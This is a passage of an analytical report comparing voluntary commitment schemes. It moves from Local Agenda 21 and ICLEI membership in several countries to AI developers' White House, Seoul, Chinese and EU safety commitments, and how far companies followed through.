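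In October 1999 Kyonggi, the province surrounding Seoul, became the first Korean authority to pass an ordinance allowing it to fund LA21 work from its budget. It gave about 150 million won (roughly 300,000 German marks) to 17 projects run by environmental groups that year. Reviewers then identified the best and worst performers and considered these findings when choosing projects for 2000. Kim, who also headed the council that ran this scheme, says it made groups more likely to complete their projects.

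LA21 lasted longer in South Korea than in most of Europe. *Local sustainability enters the mainstream* (Rok and Kuhn, 2012) reports that 86% of local governments had an LA21 council by 2012. But national priorities had already shifted. In 2010 a new law on low-carbon growth took precedence over the 2007 sustainable development law, and IGES, a Japanese environmental research institute, reports that cooperation between central and local government has since declined.

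### Turkey: a UN project with local partners

Turkey's campaign began in September 1997 as a project of the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The Istanbul-based regional branch of the International Union of Local Authorities ran it. In a 2004 evaluation of its own work in Turkey, UNDP describes a pilot phase in nine cities and an extension to 50 in 2000.

About $2 million came from Capacity 21, a UNDP fund for putting Agenda 21 into practice. Governments supplied another $4.5 million, including $3 million from Turkey and $1.3 million from Switzerland. The total was about $130,000 for each of the 50 cities over roughly seven years. The union had only one coordinator and one finance officer for the whole programme, and for much of the period UNDP had only one professional supporting it.

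The project mainly produced city councils, which were forums separate from the elected municipal councils. They ranged from 100 members in small cities to about 800 in the largest. Members came from local government, business, trade unions, universities, neighbourhoods and civic groups, and usually divided into working groups on subjects such as the environment, women and young people. The forums were only advisory, but some had influence. In Diyarbakır, for example, the forum had to discuss any project costing more than 10% of the municipal budget.

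Some elected councillors saw the forums as rivals. In March 1998 the interior ministry issued a decree supporting the forums and making clear that they would not take over the councillors' responsibilities. By the end of the pilot phase, more local authorities had applied than the organisers had planned for. The decree, which cost the government almost nothing, probably helped, because Turkish municipalities were used to close control from the capital and might otherwise have hesitated.

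The figure of 50 may have been the planned number of municipalities rather than the actual number in 2002. Genli Yigiter and Yirmibesoglu (2003), in *Local Agenda 21 and Practices in Turkey*, report 46 participating municipalities a year later and say the project was expected to reach 50. UNDP also found that the list of towns differed between documents.

Most praise for the campaign comes from organisations with a stake in it. Capacity 21 helped fund the project and collaborated on the ICLEI survey in which Alebon and Klinsky call the project "extremely successful". UNDP's evaluators were also positive, but they relied on quick reviews because nobody had evaluated the programme in depth before it was renewed. They reported that the benefits had already faded in a few cities and could fade in most unless the forums gained a say over municipal budgets.

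Turkish cities may have joined LA21 for reasons unrelated to sustainable development. Göktolga and Ekici (2016), in *A Local Governance Experience in Turkey*, observe that it was concentrated in the urbanised west and in the east and south-east, where many Kurds live. They argue that western cities used it to deal with the problems of rapid growth, and eastern ones to express their identity and demand more democracy. Only four of the 46 municipalities on the 2003 list were in Central Anatolia, which fits the geography they describe. But Göktolga and Ekici inferred the motives from where the cities were, without asking the cities about them.

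In 2005 a municipal law made the forums part of Turkish local government. It required municipalities to support them and the elected council to consider their opinions at its next meeting. Turkey therefore kept LA21's method of participation, whereas Denmark had written its environmental planning into law. Göktolga and Ekici think the forums still depend too much on municipalities, which bear the whole cost and tend to treat them as their own departments.

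### What poorer municipalities lacked

Municipalities in Africa and Latin America said they lacked money and strong links with international institutions. These links mattered more to them because the institutions might fund them. African municipalities also said they lacked expertise, and Latin American ones said they lacked information and national programmes. These answers again come only from the few municipalities that had started an LA21 and replied to ICLEI.

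A lack of legal powers could make a shortage of money worse, as it did in Turkey. No Turkish law mentioned LA21 before 2005, so municipalities that wanted to fund it struggled to find a legal basis for doing so. Göktolga and Ekici add that some cities used this as an excuse for having no LA21. Latin American municipalities also asked their governments to delegate more powers, though the similar complaint from North America suggests that the problem was not confined to poor countries.

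Consultation was not necessarily weaker in poorer countries. Alebon and Klinsky report that 86% of responding municipalities in low-income countries had a local stakeholder group, against 72% in high-income countries, and that the groups in low-income countries had much more say in decisions. Donors may have insisted on consultation, or perhaps only the most committed municipalities in poor countries joined. Plans also differed by region. In Africa, 90% of respondents named poverty reduction as a priority, while 55% of those in Asia-Pacific built their LA21 mainly around environmental protection.

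Donor money could start an LA21 in a poor municipality, but the name, and perhaps the work, then depended on the donor. Rok and Kuhn say that Latin American municipalities replaced the name LA21 with local terms after donor-funded projects ended. Some of the work may have continued under the new names, as it did in parts of Sweden and Britain.

### The United States: other names and other pledges

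Few of the 87 American processes ICLEI counted were called LA21, and even the term "sustainable development" met resistance. According to Rok and Kuhn, some local governments considered it jargon and thought "development" meant the opposite of sustainability. The North American municipalities that replied to ICLEI were mostly concerned with managing growth, and over 90% of them named land use as a priority.

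American cities were more willing to join voluntary climate schemes. From 2005, more than 1,000 mayors signed an agreement to cut their cities' emissions in line with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States had declined to ratify. Krause, a public administration researcher at the University of Kansas, reports that local government membership of ICLEI's American climate programme grew almost fivefold between 2005 and 2010.

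The climate agreement grew without national government support, partly as a protest against federal inaction. This does not fit the idea that municipalities join in large numbers only when higher levels of government encourage them. But even 1,000 mayors were a small minority in a country with tens of thousands of local governments, so signing the agreement was not general practice either.

### The campaign against Agenda 21

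By 2011, conservative activists were describing Agenda 21 as a UN plan to take control of land and restrict private property. Many belonged to the Tea Party, a movement that began in 2009 to protest against federal spending and taxes. ICLEI was an obvious target because it had promoted LA21, begun with UN support and had members in hundreds of American cities. Activists told councils that paying ICLEI's dues gave a foreign organisation influence over local planning.

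Not all opponents were conservatives. Krause quotes a flyer from a group called Democrats Against UN Agenda 21, which claimed that ICLEI's emissions goals would let local governments control where people lived and what they ate. Rosa Koire, who spoke for the group, replied to Krause that governments had agreed to Agenda 21 without telling their citizens and that unelected regional boards were carrying it out. Concern about unelected planning boards is an ordinary political objection that doesn't require belief in a UN plot. But Agenda 21 was not binding, and ICLEI had no power to impose anything on its members.

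The campaign soon reached party leaders and state legislatures. In January 2012 the Republican National Committee passed a resolution against Agenda 21. Later that year, Alabama enacted a law forbidding the state and its local governments to adopt policies traceable to Agenda 21 that restrict property rights without due process. The US Constitution already required due process, so this ban changed little. The law also barred the state and its local governments from paying or making agreements with organisations that the UN had enlisted to help carry out Agenda 21, which could have included ICLEI.

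### Which cities left ICLEI

Membership of ICLEI's American programme is only a stand-in for LA21. Members paid dues and promised to work through five milestones:

1. Measure greenhouse gas emissions.
2. Set a target for reducing them.
3. Write a climate plan.
4. Carry out the plan.
5. Monitor the results.

A member could do all this without drawing up a broader plan with its residents, and a city could run something like an LA21 without joining ICLEI. ICLEI membership and LA21 are still comparable in some ways, because both were voluntary, ICLEI promoted both, and activists attacked both as parts of the same plan. Membership also has an advantage as evidence because cities could end it, whereas LA21 resolutions usually stayed in force.

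*The Local Climate Policy Dynamic* (Krause, Feiock and Yi, 2013), an early version of their research, reports that membership fell 22%, from just over 580 cities in 2010 to about 450 in 2012. Krause later reported a similar percentage fall from a peak of about 700, probably using a broader definition.

For the final study, the three researchers examined 526 cities with more than 10,000 inhabitants that had belonged to ICLEI at some point between 2007 and 2012. They tested whether politics, financial trouble or a lack of results under the programme best predicted which cities left. They found that:

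- Cities that voted more heavily Republican were more likely to leave. Diepenbrock (2015), in *Politics, lack of progress drive cities to drop climate-protection commitments, study finds*, gives the effect as 0.7% for each additional percentage point of the vote won by the Republican presidential candidate in 2012. A city where the candidate did 20 points better would thus be about 14% more likely to leave.
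- Cities with active Tea Party groups were no more likely to leave than other cities.
- Financial conditions, such as unemployment and home foreclosures, made no meaningful difference.
- Each completed milestone made a city about 4% more likely to stay. Cities could complete the five milestones once for their own operations and once for the wider community, so a city that had completed all ten was almost 40% less likely to leave than a similar one that had completed none.

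Preliminary results in the 2013 version had instead suggested that pressure from interest groups, especially the strength of local Tea Party activity, influenced cities' decisions to leave. The explanations listed for that version did not include the general political leaning of a city's voters. Tea Party groups were presumably more active in conservative places, so their apparent effect may have disappeared once the researchers took the Republican vote into account.

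The campaign against Agenda 21 may still have had an effect, despite the final result. ICLEI had gained members for years in cities that were already conservative, so their political leaning alone cannot explain why many left after 2010. The campaign may have turned an uncontroversial membership into a partisan issue. Even where no Tea Party group was active, councils could hear its claims from state politicians, national media or a few residents. Krause writes that the campaign influenced some cities' decisions.

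The finding about money needs a similar qualification. The federal stimulus of 2009 gave local governments and other recipients $3.2 billion in energy grants, and Krause reports that some cities abandoned their efforts when the grants ran out. The grants ran out across the country at about the same time, so a comparison of richer and poorer cities could easily miss the effect of losing them.

Many members had not completed a single milestone after several years, and these cities were the most likely to leave. This is the most interesting result for voluntary schemes in general. Completing a milestone may have given officials something worth defending. But cities with committed leaders were more likely both to complete milestones and to stay, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

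### What the cities did after leaving

Leaving ICLEI seems to have had little effect on what cities did. Yi, Krause and Feiock (2016), in *Back-Pedaling or Continuing Quietly*, used surveys of cities' sustainability work from 2010 and 2014. Like the Spanish study of environmental spending, they compared the change among members that left with the change among those that stayed, and they found no significant effect of leaving.

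Krause reports that most cities did more on climate, energy and sustainability in 2014 than in 2010, and that cities that had left ICLEI expanded their work at a similar rate to those that had stayed. A council could therefore satisfy opponents by ending its membership while its staff carried on with the work. It may also be that membership already made little difference by 2010. Krause suggests that ICLEI's main contribution had come earlier, when it made cities aware that they could help to reduce emissions.

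This evidence is limited because cities described their own activities, and four years may be too short to notice the loss of a long-term plan. A city could also keep up many small projects while abandoning its overall emissions target. Even so, counting withdrawals would have greatly overstated the decline in activity, just as counting signatures overstates how much adopters do. AI companies that have weakened their published pledges may likewise have changed their practices by more or less than they changed their documents.

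### Why mayors sign

In the summer of 2017, researchers at Boston University asked 115 mayors of American cities with more than 75,000 inhabitants why they thought mayors joined networks and agreements of this kind. Lusk and Gunkel, in *Cities Joining Ranks*, grouped the answers, and mayors could give more than one:

| Reason | Mayors naming it |
|---|---|
| Speaking with a collective voice | 32% |
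| Signalling to constituents | 25% |
| Sharing best practices and information | 23% |
| Filling a perceived leadership vacuum | 14% |
| Sharing resources and saving money | 8% |
| Sharing accountability | 4% |

Mayors cited political reasons more often than practical help. Some described pressure from residents, including one who "got a lot of grief from constituents" for refusing to sign an agreement. Another said some mayors only wanted publicity and that "all you had to do is sign your name". Because the question was about mayors in general, respondents could attribute motives to others that they would not admit to having themselves. Their answers may therefore be franker than usual, but they are also partly guesswork.

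These motives help explain why party mattered when cities left ICLEI. If a mayor joins to send voters a message, membership becomes a liability once those voters dislike the message. Lusk and Gunkel found the same partisan pattern in the membership of ten environmental networks across 468 cities. Very few cities that gave the Republican presidential candidate at least half their votes in 2008 belonged to more than one network. One exception was Carmel, Indiana, whose Republican mayor had long been active on climate change.

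Larger cities were also more likely to take part, as in Germany and the Basque Country. Lusk and Gunkel studied 15 city networks, including some on other subjects, such as gun violence and broadband. The median population was 142,000 for cities in at least one network and just under 104,000 for cities in none. Of the 50 largest American cities, 44 belonged to two or more networks.

ICLEI's American branch had roughly 450 member cities in 2012 and 165 by January 2018, though the two counts may define membership differently. By then cities had many alternatives. Of the 15 networks, only ICLEI and one other charged dues. Climate Mayors, which was free and let cities choose their own emissions goals, had 389 members.

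The most demanding networks were generally much smaller. The Carbon Neutral Cities Alliance, whose members commit to cutting emissions by at least 80% by 2050, had eight American cities. The Global Covenant of Mayors was an exception, with 138 American cities even though it required a target, a plan and public progress reports. The membership figures do not show how many of those cities met these requirements.

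## The White House and Seoul commitments: which AI developers followed through

Between July 2023 and February 2025, 26 AI companies signed at least one of two sets of voluntary safety commitments. Sixteen made eight promises to the White House. Twenty signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten companies signed both.

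Public evidence showed that White House signers had done, on average, about half of what they promised. The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because each company was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published one, including nine of the 11 American companies but only three of the nine others.

### What the White House asked for

The Biden administration collected signatures in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They all made essentially the same eight commitments:

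1. Test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images.
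6. Report publicly what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support public education about AI.

The White House commitments took effect immediately and were to last until laws covered the same issues. The Biden administration set up no system to monitor them, and a company that did nothing faced no penalty. The commitments remained in place after the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, but the administration that had asked for them had left office.

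### How the White House signers scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the wording required. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

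The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Companies probably do more than their scores reflect, because publishing security details can help thieves.

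The low score for vulnerability rewards is better evidence of inaction, because companies that offer these rewards have good reason to advertise them. People can't respond to an offer they don't know about. The average score was 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

Some of the high scores meant little. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, at 92%, partly because the half that made no such models received full marks. Each of those companies gained four of the 30 available points, or 13 percentage points of its total score. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to attract customers. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arranged to share non-public information with the government.

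Companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than researchers did. Wang and colleagues report that Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its reward scheme for reporting vulnerabilities but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic set a better example with a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its voluntary commitments.

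### Early and late signers

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The two-month difference is too short to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act before the researchers scored them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. Several September signers, such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, mainly sell software or services rather than the most capable models.

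Scores differed even more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its six members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They averaged 74%, and each scored higher than every non-member. The July signers were these six companies and Inflection, which scored 37%. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

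The Forum may have helped its members, since it publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments. But it was founded by companies that already worked on frontier safety, so we would expect its members to score well even if it had done nothing. Similarly, the scores measure how well companies' practices matched their promises, but they don't show that the promises changed those practices, because Wang and colleagues did not score companies before they signed or any that never signed.

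### What companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments were more specific than the White House ones. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signers, including Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, bringing the total to 20.

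The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. It asks each company to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them;
- describe how it will keep risks below those thresholds;
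- say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all.

Companies also promised to give staff the responsibility and resources to do this, to report publicly on their progress, and to explain outsiders' role in checking it. But they could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The text names nobody to judge whether a company has used this exception fairly.

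A company that missed the deadline faced no penalty, and neither government appointed an inspector. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that when the British science ministry was asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". In an earlier commitment, four developers had agreed in November 2023 to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but according to Politico, three had yet to do so by late April 2024.

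### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks. The table sorts the 20 signers by home country, using the list as of December 2025.

| Home country | Published | Not published | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection | 9 of 11 |
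| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung | 1 of 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | None | 1 of 1 |
| France | None | Mistral | 0 of 1 |

IBM published a summary of how it already manages AI, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either document as a framework for severe risks.

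METR's role resembles ICLEI's in LA21. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, offers companies example drafts and advice, and counts the frameworks they publish. But its count is easier to trust than ICLEI's because anyone can read the frameworks, whereas ICLEI relied mostly on totals from municipal associations.

The Seoul deadline probably had some effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with frameworks in March 2025. Seoul did not prompt three of these, since Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its first framework days before the summit. The other nine companies published theirs within ten months after the summit. METR's December edition still counted 12, so no more companies published in the nine months after March, when the deadline had passed and those without a framework had no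 new date to meet.

The count for late 2026 is less certain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June, covers only seven of the 20 signers. Five of those had frameworks by 2025, and the Index still lists the other two, Mistral and Zhipu, as having signed without publishing one. It does not cover IBM, Inflection, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI or MiniMax, none of which had published by December 2025. The total is still 12 if none of these six has published since then, and 18 if all of them have, which would include all 11 American companies and seven of the nine others. A total near 12 is more likely because the count did not rise during 2025.

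New safety frameworks from American developers would be weaker evidence of voluntary follow-through than the earlier ones, because since January 2026 a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### Could the American lead be chance?

In December 2025, 82% of the American signers had published a framework, compared with 33% of the others. With only 20 companies, a gap this wide could be a coincidence. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this improbable if nationality made no difference.

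There are 125,970 ways to choose 12 publishers from 20 companies. In 5,025 of them, at least nine of the 12 are American. In another 3,135, the other countries lead by a margin at least as improbable. The two-sided probability, or *p*, is therefore

(5,025 + 3,135) ÷ 125,970 ≈ 0.065.

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05, so the gap is only suggestive. The result also depends on how we treat a few companies:

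- If IBM's and Samsung's documents count as frameworks, the shares become ten of 11 and four of nine, and *p* falls to 0.050.
- Without the three Chinese companies, the shares are nine of 11 and three of six, and *p* rises to 0.28.
- If all six uncertain companies have published since December 2025, *p* is 0.19.

The gap is therefore largely between American and Chinese signers. Companies from the remaining countries split evenly, with three publishing and three not.

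### Size, revenue and home government

Revenue explains little about which companies published a framework, though large companies might find it easier to write one because they can spare lawyers and safety researchers. Seven signers had annual revenues above about $50 billion in 2024: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. Five of them published a framework, as did seven of the 13 smaller companies. That difference could easily be chance (*p* is about 0.64). Magic, a small start-up, wrote a framework, while Samsung, one of the world's largest electronics companies, produced one only for its own devices.

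This differs from the pattern among German municipalities, where large cities almost always joined LA21 and villages rarely did. Even a small AI developer employs specialists and can write a framework of a few pages, so cost probably did not stop the others from publishing one. Testing models thoroughly costs much more, so size may matter more for carrying out a framework than for publishing one.

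Membership of the Frontier Model Forum again fits the results better. All six companies that belonged to it in 2024 published frameworks, compared with six of the other 14 signers. The six members are all American and account for most of the lead that American companies have over the rest. Among non-members, three of the five American companies published frameworks, compared with three of the nine companies from elsewhere. This does not prove that the Forum caused its members to publish, since three of the six had frameworks before Seoul.

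A company's home government does not explain much about whether it published a safety framework either. South Korea co-hosted the summit, but only one of its two companies published one. Of the two companies from the United Arab Emirates, only G42 did. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, so G42's American partner may have mattered more than its own government. France hosted the summit that served as the deadline, but its only signer, Mistral, did not publish in time.

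Pressure from Washington also probably does not explain the later American frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. The companies may have been thinking of customers, foreign governments or their rivals, but the publication record does not show their motives.

A company's score on the White House commitments did not reliably predict whether it would publish a safety framework, the main document the Seoul commitments ask for. IBM scored 53% in Wang and colleagues' study, higher than Nvidia (50%) or Cohere (43%), but of the three, only Nvidia and Cohere published a framework.

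### What the published frameworks contain

Publishing a framework was only the first step in follow-through. METR compared the contents of the 12 and found that all of them described safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability. Other elements were less common:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Security for model weights | 11 of 12 |
| Thresholds based on a model's capabilities | 9 of 12 |
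| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 of 12 |

Seoul signers promised to set thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a dangerous model. By METR's classification, only six of the 20 signers had frameworks with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This test is slightly too strict, because the Seoul text also allowed other kinds of thresholds. Several companies have since weakened their promises to pause.

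*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same 12 frameworks and found that their commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had kept its word. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would still score only 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Most developers could therefore improve considerably by adopting practices that other companies already had.

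Days after the Paris summit, the Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, also found that most of the original 16 signers had not fully kept their promise. Its examples included Mistral, which had not published a framework, and Meta and xAI, which METR counts as having published one. The results differ because METR records whether a framework exists, while the Midas Project also judged whether it contained what the company had promised.

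### China: two sets of commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in May 2024, though not necessarily because others lacked interest. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance launched its own AI Safety Commitments. The text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 initial signers. They include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and a ByteDance subsidiary, as well as all three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to:

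1. appoint someone to lead on safety and set up teams to manage risk;
2. test models before releasing or updating them;
3. protect training data and users' data;
4. secure the software and hardware that run their models;
5. disclose their safety measures and their models' abilities and limits;
6. research the risks of newer applications such as AI agents and robots.

Much of the Chinese text resembles the Seoul text, and Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired it. But its signatories do not commit to publish a framework, meet a deadline or stop developing a dangerous model. They commit only to "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer suggests that the omitted limits may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown. The Chinese text does include more than the Seoul text on data security and on open-source models, which anyone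 can download and modify.

The Chinese commitments also had closer government support. The industry ministry guides the alliance and oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that announced the commitments. An industry pledge that the alliance developed in 2019 and 2020 became part of the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore had reason to see the new commitments as a preview of regulation, and to care more about a scheme backed by their own ministry than about one from London and Seoul.

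*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that none of the Chinese companies had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by October 2025. Zhipu had shown interest in safety in other ways. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, praised safety measures in the announcement at Seoul and later signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. No corporate leader at the other eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had signed that statement.

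China's domestic commitments are more disputed. Elmgren and colleagues report that the organisers repeated and slightly expanded them in July 2025, and that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. A reader's comment under the article calls this misleading, saying that the second round was only a work plan for the future and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments. If so, the Chinese scheme produced progress reports within seven months, which the White House never required, though these would still be the companies' own accounts of their work.

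Some testing came from outside the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests, published in July 2025, of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, which presumably leaves two in a higher category. But CAICT reported most results without naming the models, so the tests put little public pressure on any one company.

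The most detailed Chinese framework came from an organisation that had not signed at Seoul, so a count of signers would miss it. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The laboratory also analysed the risks of Chinese and foreign models, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated that analysis in February 2026.

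Chinese developers were also changing their practices in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model in September and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. These are signs of work on safety, but without a published framework it is hard to tell what a company has committed to do when a model proves dangerous.

### Independent ratings in 2026

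The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades developers about twice a year. For its July 2026 index, it collected public documents and sent a questionnaire to nine companies, five of which replied. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence covered 37 indicators, but each expert decided how much weight to give them. Scores could range from 0 to 4.3.

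| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework published | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 | C- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 | F |
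| Mistral | Yes | No | 0.33 | F |

Signing alone made no visible difference. The two signers without a framework averaged 0.61, slightly less than the 0.67 of the two companies that had never signed. Zhipu, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, had almost identical scores. The five companies with a framework averaged 1.78, but this does not show that publishing one made them safer, since the index gives credit for the framework itself. xAI published one and still received a failing grade overall. The Future of Life Institute said xAI's procedures did not link crossing a threshold to any decision about deployment.

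The institute's own views probably affect the scores somewhat. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and endorsed the superintelligence statement that the institute organised. But the four leading companies also scored well in Wang and colleagues' study, which used different criteria and evidence from 18 months earlier. However, both ratings tend to favour companies that publish a lot, so their agreement is weaker evidence about what happens inside the companies.

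Basic facts can be hard to establish when they come from the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a table from November 2025, listed Zhipu as having published a framework and as carrying it out. A month later METR listed the framework as unpublished, as does the institute's 2026 index. The November table also described xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", citing the company's reply to the questionnaire. xAI did not reply in 2026, and the new index lists implementation only as in progress.

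## The EU code of practice: a voluntary code backed by law

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act imposes the duties behind it on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. A company can sign the code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or show this another way.

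By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese developer had signed. The Commission gained the power to fine companies under these rules in August 2026. By December it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI.

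### Duties in the Act, methods in the code

The Act has two levels of duty. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

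The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission estimates that such training costs tens of millions of euros, and says only a handful of companies develop these models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to five to 15 providers. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

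The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and its safety chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The law firm Paul, Weiss adds that the code creates no binding obligations of its own. A signatory that breaks a promise in the code has therefore not necessarily broken the law, though the Commission would have good reason to check.

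### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter contains ten commitments. For a new model, a signatory goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework and finalises it at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
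3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
4. It compares the results with risk levels it has defined in advance, leaving a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.
5. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards or withholds the model, and then assesses the risks again.
6. It sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office agrees that it is acting in good faith. It normally updates the report every six months while the model is among its most capable.
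7. After release, it monitors how people use the model and gives independent evaluators free access to it, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

A signatory must also report a serious incident within a fixed period after learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

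Companies that sign the chapter commit to a framework with risk thresholds, as in the Seoul commitments, but the chapter also sets deadlines and names a public body to receive the documents. Each company still chooses its thresholds and decides whether a risk is acceptable.

Outsiders may learn less from the code than from the Seoul commitments, because the code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only "as necessary". Mistral signed the code but had not published a framework by mid-2026, though it may have given one to the AI Office privately. We therefore cannot tell how many companies are following the code by counting published frameworks.

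### Who signed and who refused

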